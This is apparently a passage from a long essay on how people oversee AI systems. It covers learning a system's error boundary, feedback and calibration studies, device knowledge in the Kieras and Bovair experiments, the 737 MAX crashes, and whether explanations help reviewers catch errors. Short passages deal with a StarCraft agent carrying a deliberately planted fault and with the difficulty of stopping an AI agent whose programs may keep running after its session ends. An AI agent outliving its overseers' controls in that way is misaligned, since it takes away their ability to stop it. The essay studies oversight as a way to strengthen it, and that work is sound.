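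Carrying a record over to new conditions can require much less than explaining the whole network. If an update changes only how the worklist displays flags, anyone with a device model can see that the network's past scores still apply. If the hospital lowers the threshold for a flag, staff can apply the new threshold to the old scores and count the errors again. A new scanner is harder, because the engineer has to show that the network does not respond to anything that differs between the two machines. She might do this by looking inside the network, or by scanning suitable test objects on both machines and comparing the scores. Either way, she needs to justify only one claim about the network.

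When neither the record nor the prior is good enough, designers can rely less on the system. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British guidance for nuclear power stations, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in every 10,000 times it had to act. If the station needed to be safer than that, they had to add separate protection.

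## What people learn from watching a system work

A radiologist who has used a bleed detector for a year has seen thousands of its outputs. People who think a track record is enough for oversight, or that overseers mainly need to know where a system fails, assume that this experience gives her accurate expectations of the tool. Kandul et al. (2023) consider predictability essential for effective human control, and point out that someone could predict a system's performance from its past accuracy without an explanation of how it works. But the radiologist sees the tool's results one scan at a time rather than in a table, and often doesn't learn whether an output was right.

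### Regular errors and prompt feedback

Daniel Kahneman studied the mistakes experts make, and Gary Klein studied how firefighters and nurses make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that visible cues reliably go with particular outcomes, and people must have a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighting largely meets both conditions, but picking individual shares does not, however long someone has done it. They also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can feel sure of an intuition even where there was nothing to learn.

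An environment is regular for an overseer when the system's errors correlate with something she can see. Some oversight jobs come close to meeting both conditions. A person with an insulin pump finds out within hours whether a dose worked, and an air traffic controller soon sees where an aircraft has gone. At the other extreme, a manager who screens job applicants with an AI system never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed. A regulator makes few decisions about any one kind of system and may wait years for the results.

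The radiologist is somewhere in between. She can often recognise a false alarm by looking at the area the tool has outlined, but if she and the tool both miss a bleed, she may never find out. Particular kinds of error are also rare. Calcified tissue caused 14 false alarms in the 1,315 scans of the British audit, so a radiologist who reads 30 scans a shift would see one such alarm about every three shifts and need about a month of daily shifts to see ten.

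### Learning where Marvin fails

Bansal and colleagues tested how the shape of an AI's error boundary affects people's ability to learn it. They reused the game from their experiment on updates, in which an AI called Marvin labeled objects on an assembly line as defective or not, and workers either accepted its answer or paid for the right one. The researchers decided at random which objects counted as defective, so workers could not judge the objects themselves and had to learn when to trust Marvin. Workers got feedback after every round.

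Workers learned gradually but unevenly. In one game, Marvin failed on all small circles. One worker learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to distrust it on those, then made another mistake on a red one. It took this worker about 45 rounds to realise that colour made no difference.

The researchers then varied the boundary's complexity. Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because they had more possible patterns to consider.

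Workers had more trouble when Marvin's errors were partly random. In some versions, Marvin made errors only on objects that fitted the pattern, but sometimes got those right. More workers made the best choice as these games went on, although they were slower to trust Marvin when its errors were less consistent. In another version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, and the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to 50%.

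Part of the reason may be that these workers had less to gain from accepting Marvin's answers. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents and a wrong one lost 16, so outside the pattern, accepting earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents in the version without random errors. So a worker who always paid for the computation gave up very little.

The experiment probably makes learning look easier than it is. Each version had only 25 workers. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, but some of those people may have tried and failed to learn the pattern. A bleed detector's errors are also most like those in the last version of the game, since it gets some blurred scans right and some sharp ones wrong. Still, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI error, so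 there is not much other evidence to weigh against these results.

### People revise their expectations too slowly

People learn less than they should even when feedback is immediate and perfect. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and after each round participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

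The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' theorem, under which an estimate should change by:

(*f* − *m*) / (*n*₀ + *t*)

Here *f* is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong, *m* is the estimate before that answer, and *t* is the number of answers seen so far, including the latest. The number of past answers that would carry as much weight as the person's initial opinion is *n*₀. The researchers calculated it by asking participants beforehand how one right or wrong answer would change their estimate. Suppose someone starts at 50% and is as sure of that as if she had already seen four answers, so *n*₀ is 4. A correct first answer should raise her estimate by 0.5/5, or 10 percentage points, to 60%.

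Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula required. The benchmark used their own predictions of how they would react, so they learned more slowly than they had expected.

They also carried expectations from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher than another person's began the next task about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since a system that is bad at one task may well be bad at another. But carrying expectations over misled people here, and it could mislead users of a chatbot that writes very well but is much less reliable at planning a journey.

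### Errors that don't follow human difficulty

When a person answers a hard question correctly, we can usually assume they could also answer an easier one. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, show that people make the same assumption about AI. They gave ChatGPT 3.5, an early chatbot, 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but it was no more likely to fail the problems most people failed than the others.

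Participants were paid for accurate predictions but still expected ChatGPT to struggle with the problems people find hard. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants put ChatGPT's chance of success about 3 points lower. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

Longer experience corrected this only partly. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 choices about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while the person was right 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a person, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds of problem, and 55% found the best policy.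 When the researchers presented it as a plain black box, 15% ended up choosing it for both, and 73% found the best policy.

The feedback was prompt and clear, but participants saw only the results of their own choices. Someone who always picked the AI never found out that a person would have done better on easy problems. The loss from always picking the AI was also small enough to be hard to notice from experience. Over the 20 problems covered by the final decision, the best policy would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, and using the AI for everything would produce 13.2.

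People can also conclude too much from a strange mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents wrong answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some were less like mistakes a person would make. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where to install one or, more strangely, recommend baby food. Parents who saw the stranger errors lost more trust in the chatbot, and 39% of them chose to receive a link to it, compared with 49% of the others. Yet parents had rated most of its answers as highly useful.

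### From one answer to the next

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people generalise from a single answer. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they often had good reason to think the questions were related, but the model didn't always perform as they expected. One model correctly tracked which positions the players in a football match had swapped, then failed on an almost identical problem.

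Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a better model can lead to worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first model sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic. A user who tries the second concludes that it can do all mathematics. If she gives it 100 questions of each kind, it gets a third of them wrong, while the weaker model correctly answers everything it is given.

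To see whether real models had this problem, they scored each model's answers against the expectations that people would form. For one answer, the score is:

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the person's estimate of the probability that it will be right, and using a wrong answer is *α* times as bad as missing a right one. A sensible user relies on the model only if *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). GPT-4 had the best average score of eight models when the two mistakes were equally bad, so that users needed to be only 50% sure. But it had the worst when using a wrong answer was 99 times as bad, which meant users needed to be 99% sure.

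The researchers conclude that larger models can induce false confidence, but the evidence is rather thin. At the highest stakes, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the much weaker Alpaca 0.392, so people would have given a wrong answer from either model a little over a 60% chance of being right. These estimates also came from a program trained to imitate the participants, not from people who had used GPT-4. Newer models get most of these questions right, but their rarer errors also give users fewer chances to learn where they occur.

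Kelly and colleagues found a similar tendency in their trivia experiment. People noticed that an AI player was better at some topics than others, but after 16 sets of questions they still underestimated the differences. They expected its abilities in art history, video games, cities and mathematics to be more closely correlated than a person's, although the human and AI players' results varied by topic about equally.

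### When the odd pattern is easy to see

A more recent experiment found weaker evidence that people mind errors on easy tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

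The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents if the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 if they were on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a pattern of errors unlike a human's if the pattern is clear. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty and a summary of how often the tool had failed, whereas Dreyfuss and Raux's participants had to find the pattern for themselves.

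Bids also fell by less than the value implied by the tool's record. If the tool had done as well for participants as in the demonstration, the chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. The average bid fell by only 6 cents, compared with that 20-cent drop in value. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have discounted its record because they doubted their own skill. But the result also fits the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues measured.

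These average bids cannot show whether people learned the error boundary, because someone who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the two changes could cancel out in the average.

### Confident wording

With a chatbot, users also judge each answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a model's answers were to be correct, then compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to each answer. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

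The researchers then reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, using phrases of doubt when it was low. People's estimates became better calibrated, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's probabilities therefore contained information that its usual wording left out. Users could not have got this information by reading more of the usual answers unless they also checked which ones were right.

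### Experience without a comparison

Experienced professionals can use a tool for hours and still be wrong about whether it helps them. In 2025, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 software developers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. After the trial, they believed AI had reduced their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it.

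The developers had plenty of feedback on whether their programs worked. But a developer who finished a task in two hours with AI never found out how long it would have taken without AI, so using the tool more would not have corrected the mistake. Many overseers have the same difficulty. A radiologist who reads a scan with the tool's output in view cannot know what she would have concluded without it.

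The slowdown result is out of date. In February 2026, METR reported a second trial in which developers from the first one took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the range of plausible values still included a small slowdown. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than in early 2025, but that the new figures were a poor guide to how much, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. They stayed out of the trial or held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. The first trial's finding about self-knowledge doesn't depend on whether AI speeds people up now.

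*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study in which people who took a test with AI overestimated their scores, and good and poor performers did so by similar amounts. On average they scored lower than the AI alone, because they sometimes accepted its wrong answers and overrode its right ones.

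### Experienced users of agents

Users of AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, can approve each action in advance or let the agent work and interrupt it if something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

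Experience probably did more than make people complacent, since complacency alone would have led them to interrupt less. Anthropic thinks users changed strategy, from checking every action to watching for signs of trouble. We would expect this from people who had learned roughly where the agent fails.

However, the data do not show whether the interruptions came at the right moments. Someone who approves every step can reject a bad action without interrupting, so interruptions may have risen partly because users stopped approving each step. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving more trusting users in the experienced group.

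Programming meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for some errors but not others. If the agent's code crashes, the user finds out at once and can learn which requests tend to cause this. A security hole, however, may go unnoticed for months. By the rule of three, even 750 sessions without a disaster would be consistent with a disaster rate as high as 4 in 1,000. An experienced user may therefore be good at predicting ordinary bugs but have almost no ability to predict the most harmful failures.

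### Telling people where the system fails

If people are slow to discover a system's error boundary, developers could tell them where it is. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* tested this with 225 people, who tried to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and others saw the answers with a warning whenever the AI was likely to be wrong, such as that it confused two kinds of bird 80% of the time.

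The researchers wrote the AI's answers in advance to control its errors. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, but on only 2 of 5 in one problem group and 1 of 5 in another.

The warnings worked best for birds. When people saw only the AI's answers, they were worse at identifying two similar woodpeckers than people who had no AI, because they accepted its mistakes. People who got warnings avoided this, and as a group they were more accurate than either the AI or people working alone. On satellite images, the warnings made no significant difference to overall accuracy, since people were already right about 90% of the time without help.

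On hotel reviews, people with warnings did better than people working alone, but still worse than the AI. The gain came entirely from reviews without a warning, on which they followed the AI more often. The researchers suggest that people who saw a warning knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know what to do about it. Yet every review was either real or fake, so if the AI was right about just 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, reversing its answer would have been right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answers in both problem groups and followed them elsewhere would have got 26 of 30 right, compared with the AI's 22.

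In each of the three tasks, people who saw warnings with the AI's answers did not do significantly better overall than people who saw the answers without warnings. With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it gives little reason to expect a large one.

A list of known failures helps most when the overseer can recognise the cases it covers and find the right answer without the system. A radiologist who is warned that calcified tissue causes false alarms can do both. A manager who is warned that a hiring system makes mistakes about applicants with unusual careers can recognise such applicants, but may have no better way to predict who would do the job well. With a chatbot, even recognising the cases can be difficult, because it may answer one question correctly and get another wrong when the two look alike to the user.

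Such a list can also include errors that no single overseer would see often enough to learn from, such as the bleeds that both a radiologist and her tool missed. But someone has to find those errors by checking outputs that nobody questioned, and repeat the check after each update. For failures that nobody has found yet, the list is no better than the overseer's own experience.

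## Whether knowing the mechanism helps when something breaks

When a system fails in a way that no list of known errors covers, the overseer has to work out what to do on the spot. If she knows the system's parts and how they connect, she may be able to tell which part has failed and what she can still do without it. Psychologists have tested this idea on a simple control panel, and it mattered in two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

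### Learning a control panel with and without a diagram

The panel in Kieras and Bovair's experiments had a power switch, a selector, two buttons and four indicator lights, and the aim was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people learned ten procedures for it, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half learned the steps by rote. The other half first studied a diagram that presented the panel as the controls of a weapon in *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship to a booster, and from there to a main and a secondary store. The selector connected one store to the weapon, and each store had its own firing button. This group had to pass a quiz on the diagram before training, but they learned very little about how a booster or a store worked inside.

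After the training, everyone took three tests, the last of them about a week later.

| | Rote | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Training time per procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Correct responses, all tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct responses after a week | 71% | 78% |
| Shortcuts taken when possible, after a week | 16% | 48% |
| Time to carry out a procedure as taught | 20.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |

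The shortcuts were possible because Kieras and Bovair had deliberately put unnecessary steps in some procedures. If the booster's light stayed off after someone turned on the power, neither store could fill, so trying to fire was pointless. People following the procedure still had to set the selector and press a button before reporting the fault. Those who had studied the diagram were much more likely to notice that they could skip these steps.

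The diagram saved a significant amount of training time on only three of the ten procedures. One was the first that people learned, and the other two introduced a broken store. On those two, the diagram group needed 183 and 137 seconds, against 390 and 380 for the rote group. Someone who knows there are two stores can see at once that if one breaks, she should use the other, but without the diagram this remedy is an arbitrary list of eight steps. A week later, the diagram group dealt correctly with a broken secondary store every time, and the rote group 63% of the time. In normal operation the difference was much smaller, because both groups were nearly always right.

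Learning the diagram took 1,141 seconds on average and saved about 760 seconds of training, so the diagram group spent over six minutes longer in total. If each further procedure had saved another 76 seconds, people would have had to learn about 15 procedures to make up the time.

The diagram group made fewer errors overall than the rote group, 174 against 300, but they made one kind more often. In about 49 of their errors, compared with 15 of the rote group's, they never pressed the first firing button because they had wrongly concluded that the machine could not work. An overseer who reasons from a half-remembered diagram may likewise shut down a system that would have worked.

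People also failed to draw some conclusions that the diagram supported. If the main store's light was on but the weapon would not fire, the weapon itself was broken, so switching to the other store could not help. About 80% of the diagram group tried it anyway, as did 90% of the rote group.

### Working out what to do

Kieras and Bovair suspected that the diagram helped because people could use it to deduce the procedures, even after they had forgotten the steps. To test this, they asked ten more people, five of whom had studied the diagram, to work out the procedures while thinking aloud.

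The diagram group took 7.4 actions on average to fire the weapon, where the minimum was seven. Four of the five people without the diagram took 26, even though they began with an easier procedure that needed only five. When the panel began to malfunction, the diagram group tried 9.2 actions per fault on their first run through the faults, compared with 23.1 for the others. People with the diagram explained their choices in terms of the parts, while those without it tried the controls from left to right, suspected the experimenters of changing the rules, or decided that the panel was behaving at random.

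Experience closed most of this gap. By their third run, the people without the diagram needed 8.2 actions per fault, about the same as the diagram group on their second, although three of the five were still hesitating or making mistakes when their time ran out. The diagram therefore helped most the first time something broke, which matters a lot if that failure can kill someone but little if the overseer can safely practise on the same faults.

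Kieras and Bovair conclude that knowing how a device works is useful if it lets people infer what to do, and that this knowledge can be "very superficial and incomplete". Its relevance to the user's actions matters far more than its depth. They point out that people can make telephone calls without knowing anything about the switching network, because the procedure is simple and well practised.

A later experiment, reported in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984), supports this conclusion by separating the connections between the parts from the general principles behind them. Some people learned only which control affected which part, without the *Star Trek* story. Others read about the weapon's imaginary physics, including how it stored energy, but learned nothing about the controls. People who knew the connections tried an average of 6.3 actions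 per situation, whether or not they also had the story. Those who had read only about the physics tried 17.7, and those who had learned nothing tried 24.3. The difference between the last two groups could have been due to chance, but with five people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from knowing the physics.

Kieras also wrote a computer program that worked out how to operate the panel from a list of its connections. The program needed 59 rules, so the useful knowledge about this machine was small enough to write down in full. Most of the rules were general enough to apply to similar devices.

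### When the plainest display did best

People who are shown a diagram may not use it. In *Communicating expertise in system operation and fault diagnosis to non-experts*, a Virginia Tech dissertation, Staderman (2003) recreated the panel on a computer screen and showed each of 50 students one of five displays. The students had to find the one procedure in a list of seven that would work. Those who saw only the panel took 25.6 seconds per trial and tried 2.55 wrong procedures on average. Those who also saw the diagram below the panel took 34.2 seconds and tried 3.28. Coloured arrows on the panel pointing out each step didn't help either.

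Staderman suggests several reasons why these results differ from Kieras and Bovair's 1984 results. The combined display was cluttered, and its two halves had different layouts. Kieras and Bovair taught people the diagram and tested them on it before letting them use the panel, whereas the students had to make sense of it as they worked. There was also no test after a delay, when a diagram might help people reconstruct steps they had forgotten.

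The task was also too easy to reward understanding. The first procedure on the list was the right one in about 30% of trials, the second in 20%, and each of the other five in 10%. Someone who ignored the lights and worked down the list would have made an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 2.2 wrong tries, fewer than any of the five groups averaged.

Staderman also treated the 250 trials for each display as independent, although they came from only ten people, so a few slow or careless students could account for much of the difference. Kieras and Bovair did the same when they compared 80% with 67%, but they had twice as many people in each group. The dissertation is weak evidence that diagrams do harm, but better evidence that a hospital shouldn't expect much from a diagram in the corner of a screen unless staff have been taught to reason with it.

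### Steering around a planted fault

People can also cope with a failing system if they know only when it fails. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment from a programme on explainable AI run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Players defended a base in a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, and could hand some of the work to an AI agent. The researchers had planted a fault that made the agent perform badly in about a third of the attacks. In one version of the fault, the agent stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers.

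Players didn't improve significantly just by using the agent. They then worked through replays with software that identified which features of the game had driven each of the agent's actions. After that, they understood the agent better, scored higher, and were better at deciding when to use it. Many also found they could prevent the failure by positioning their own soldiers to draw enemies out of the bottom left corner.

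Druce and colleagues conclude that people who understand how an AI system works can work with it better. But these players had learned a rule about the agent's behaviour. They knew nothing about the computation inside its neural network, which the software didn't show them. The software used a separate model of how features of the game influenced the agent's choices, so its output was a post hoc explanation. In the terms used for the bleed detector, the players had learned part of the agent's error boundary, and this was enough to avoid the fault and plan around it.

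This was easier in the experiment than it would normally be, because the researchers had designed the fault to follow a short rule. Even so, players needed careful coaching. Some said the agent was "scared of the big enemies", and some rejected correct explanations because no human would fail in that way. An earlier version of the experiment used a game so complicated that the researchers thought it impossible to explain a capable agent's behaviour to a non-expert in the hour available.

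### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. All 346 people on the two planes died. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was conventional software, not a neural network. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, MCAS could push the plane's nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. The plane had a sensor on each side to measure the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS used only one sensor's reading. On both flights that reading was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

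The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed, and KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found nothing about it in their manuals or training (*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily notice unintended stabiliser movement because a wheel beside them would turn, the plane would change course or the control column would become heavier. It expected them to correct the movement with the column or the trim controls, which adjust the stabiliser. If the movement continued, they were expected to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which included flipping two switches to cut power to its motor. In effect, Boeing was relying on pilots to recognise the problem from its effects and apply a practised procedure without knowing the cause.

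This had worked the night before the Lion Air crash. A mechanic had just replaced one of the sensors, and the new one read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, the plane's nose kept dropping, and the captain cut the power with the two switches. When he turned it back on, the nose dropped again, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight and adjusted the stabiliser by hand on the way to Jakarta. According to KNKT, the captain decided to use the switches after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the plane was diving. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says the off-duty pilot recognised the problem and told the others what to do.

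The captain had found and tested the control that stopped the problem, but he had not learned what caused it. In the maintenance log he reported three cockpit warnings, but not the runaway stabiliser or the switches he had used to stop it. KNKT attributes the omission to his not fully understanding how the symptoms were connected. The engineer in Jakarta therefore worked on the instruments that measure air pressure and released the plane for its next flight.

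The pilots who took over in the morning faced the same fault with less information. As soon as they left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, while other instruments contradicted the warning. They started on a checklist for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer couldn't remember its opening steps and took time to find the page. Meanwhile air traffic control gave them eight heading changes. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. For most of the flight the captain countered it by trimming the nose back up, but he didn't mention this when he handed over control. The first officer trimmed too little, and soon had to pull on the column with 103 pounds of force. The plane crashed 13 minutes after take-off.

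### What was missing

The investigators thought that device knowledge would have helped. Business Insider quotes their finding that the lack of information about MCAS made it "difficult for the flight crew to diagnose problems" and to carry out the procedures that would have corrected them. The missing information would have fitted on a card: that one sensor can trigger a system that lowers the nose, that the system can start again after it stops, and which two switches disconnect it. This kind of knowledge helped people most in Kieras's experiment.

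But the crew who landed safely didn't have this knowledge either, so it wasn't strictly necessary for saving the plane. Not having it did more obvious damage afterwards, when the captain left the most important symptom out of the log. He could still have written that the nose kept dropping until he used the switches, without knowing why, and the rules required him to report every known defect. The next crew had neither a record of how the plane had behaved nor an explanation of how it worked.

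A practised procedure existed, and AirlineRatings stresses that the crew of the fatal flight failed to follow it. However, a procedure helps only if people recognise that they need it. The other alarms pointed to a problem with the airspeed readings, and MCAS worked in bursts, so it may not have looked like the continuous runaway Boeing had in mind. The investigators concluded that the assumptions about how pilots would respond had followed industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect". They also faulted Boeing for not fully reviewing the other effects the same failure would have in the cockpit.

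A better design would have protected even a crew that knew nothing about MCAS. The Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design and certification "did not adequately consider the likelihood of loss of control". The Lion Air plane also lacked a warning that its two sensors disagreed, because the software showed that warning only on planes with an optional display. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, responds only once to a false reading, and can never push harder than a pilot can counter with the column. The company also updated its manuals and training.

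We can't separate these causes in an accident as we could in an experiment. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that investigators also blamed pilots and mechanics. But the design seems the most serious failing, because it let one bad sensor create an emergency that pilots had to diagnose within minutes. More information might not have been enough by itself. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin and American regulators issued an emergency directive, but the Ethiopian plane still crashed less than five months later.

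### How far this applies to neural networks

In the control panel, every malfunction came from parts that had stopped working, and the remedy was to bypass them or report the fault. A neural network that mistakes calcified tissue for blood usually has no broken part. Each component works as it was trained to, and the error comes from how a great many of them combine. A radiologist who knew this still couldn't switch off the source of the error without switching off the whole tool.

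She also has no short diagram of the network to learn. Kieras needed 59 rules for his panel, but nobody can yet write such a list for a large neural network. Kieras and Bovair warned that a device model of a very complex system might be too complicated to be worth learning.

Some networks may not follow a general rule that an explanation could capture. Druce and colleagues trained an agent to play Amidar, an old arcade game. The agent seemed to dodge enemies skilfully, but they couldn't find sensible reasons for its moves. When they removed the enemies, or marked parts of the board as already visited, its score collapsed. They concluded that it had memorised good moves for familiar situations. They discovered this by changing the game and watching how the agent played, without tracing its computation.

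The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a full mechanistic understanding of a network would help an overseer in an emergency, because nobody in them had anything comparable. They do support teaching her about the parts around the network, which people designed and can diagram. Suppose a bleed detector has flagged nothing all night. A radiologist who knows the path that scans take can resend one that the tool flagged last week. If the flag appears, the connection is working and there may have been no bleeds that night. If it doesn't, she knows to stop relying on the tool and can tell the engineer what she tried.

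Device knowledge may matter even more with AI agents, which can run programs and use other people's systems. To stop an agent, the overseer has to know what each control disconnects. If she closes a chat window, a program the agent started might keep running on another computer. Cancelling the agent's access to that computer could stop the agent from doing anything more there. She needs to learn and practise this beforehand, since an emergency may leave her as little time as the pilots had.

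## Whether explanations help people catch wrong outputs

Most wrong outputs come without a warning. When a bleed detector mistakes calcified tissue for blood, its flag looks the same as a correct one, and the radiologist has to notice the mistake herself. To help, designers often add an explanation, such as a heatmap of the areas that most affected the tool's score. If overseers need some understanding of how a system reasons, such explanations should help them catch errors, and researchers have tested this many times.

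### Sensitivity and readiness to intervene

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal against a noisy background. The number of errors an overseer catches depends partly on her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones. It also depends on her response bias, which is how readily she reports an error when she has some evidence of one. An overseer who rejected every output would catch every error even if she couldn't tell wrong outputs from right ones.

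Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. An overseer has time to review 135 outputs closely, and she recognises every error she reviews. If she knows only that the system is right 95% of the time, she has to choose outputs at random, and she catches about 7 errors. A second overseer has evidence that makes her suspect 80% of the wrong outputs (40) and 10% of the correct ones (95). She reviews those 135 outputs and catches 40 errors.

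Psychologists measure sensitivity with this formula:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer suspects and *F* is the share of correct outputs that she suspects. The function *z* turns each share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The first overseer picks 13.5% of both kinds, so her *d*′ is zero. The second has a *d*′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. If she became more suspicious or more trusting while her evidence stayed the same, *d*′ would not change, but her results would:

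| Overseer | Errors caught, of 50 | Correct outputs reviewed, of 950 | Total reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the success rate | 7 | 128 | 135 |
| Has evidence about each output | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Same evidence, more suspicious | 48 | 300 | 348 |
| Same evidence, more trusting | 30 | 29 | 59 |

How suspicious a reviewer should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake could do. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* points out that when a pharmacy uses AI to recognise pills, a false alarm may cause a minor disruption, while a missed error could mean a patient gets the wrong medicine.

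The second overseer's evidence could come from the system's track record instead of from inside the system. Suppose 40 of the 50 errors fell in a recognisable group of 135 outputs, such as scans of patients who had recently had brain surgery. Someone who knew this could review that group and catch the same 40. An explanation would improve on the record only if it revealed errors that the record missed. An explanation that only reassured the overseer would make her catch fewer errors.

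### A model that anyone could read

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested a model simple enough to show in full. In four experiments, 3,800 people used the model to help them estimate the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood. The simplest version started from a constant and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants could see these figures, and others saw only the estimate. Another version used eight features but gave the same estimates for almost all the flats, so any difference in behaviour probably came from how the researchers presented the model.

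People who saw the simple model's figures were the best at predicting its estimates. But on ordinary flats they didn't follow those estimates more closely than other participants did, even though participants would on average have done better by copying them.

The study also included flats that the model badly overpriced. One had 726 square feet, one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone. People who could see how the model reached its estimate corrected it less than people who couldn't.

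The same thing happened when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American levels. In the third experiment, people priced every flat before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It came back in the fourth, except among people who saw a message that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the figures distracted people from the flat itself.

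### Highlighted words and heatmaps

Several earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much better at the task than the people. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate, an explanation could raise people's scores just by persuading them to accept its answers more often.

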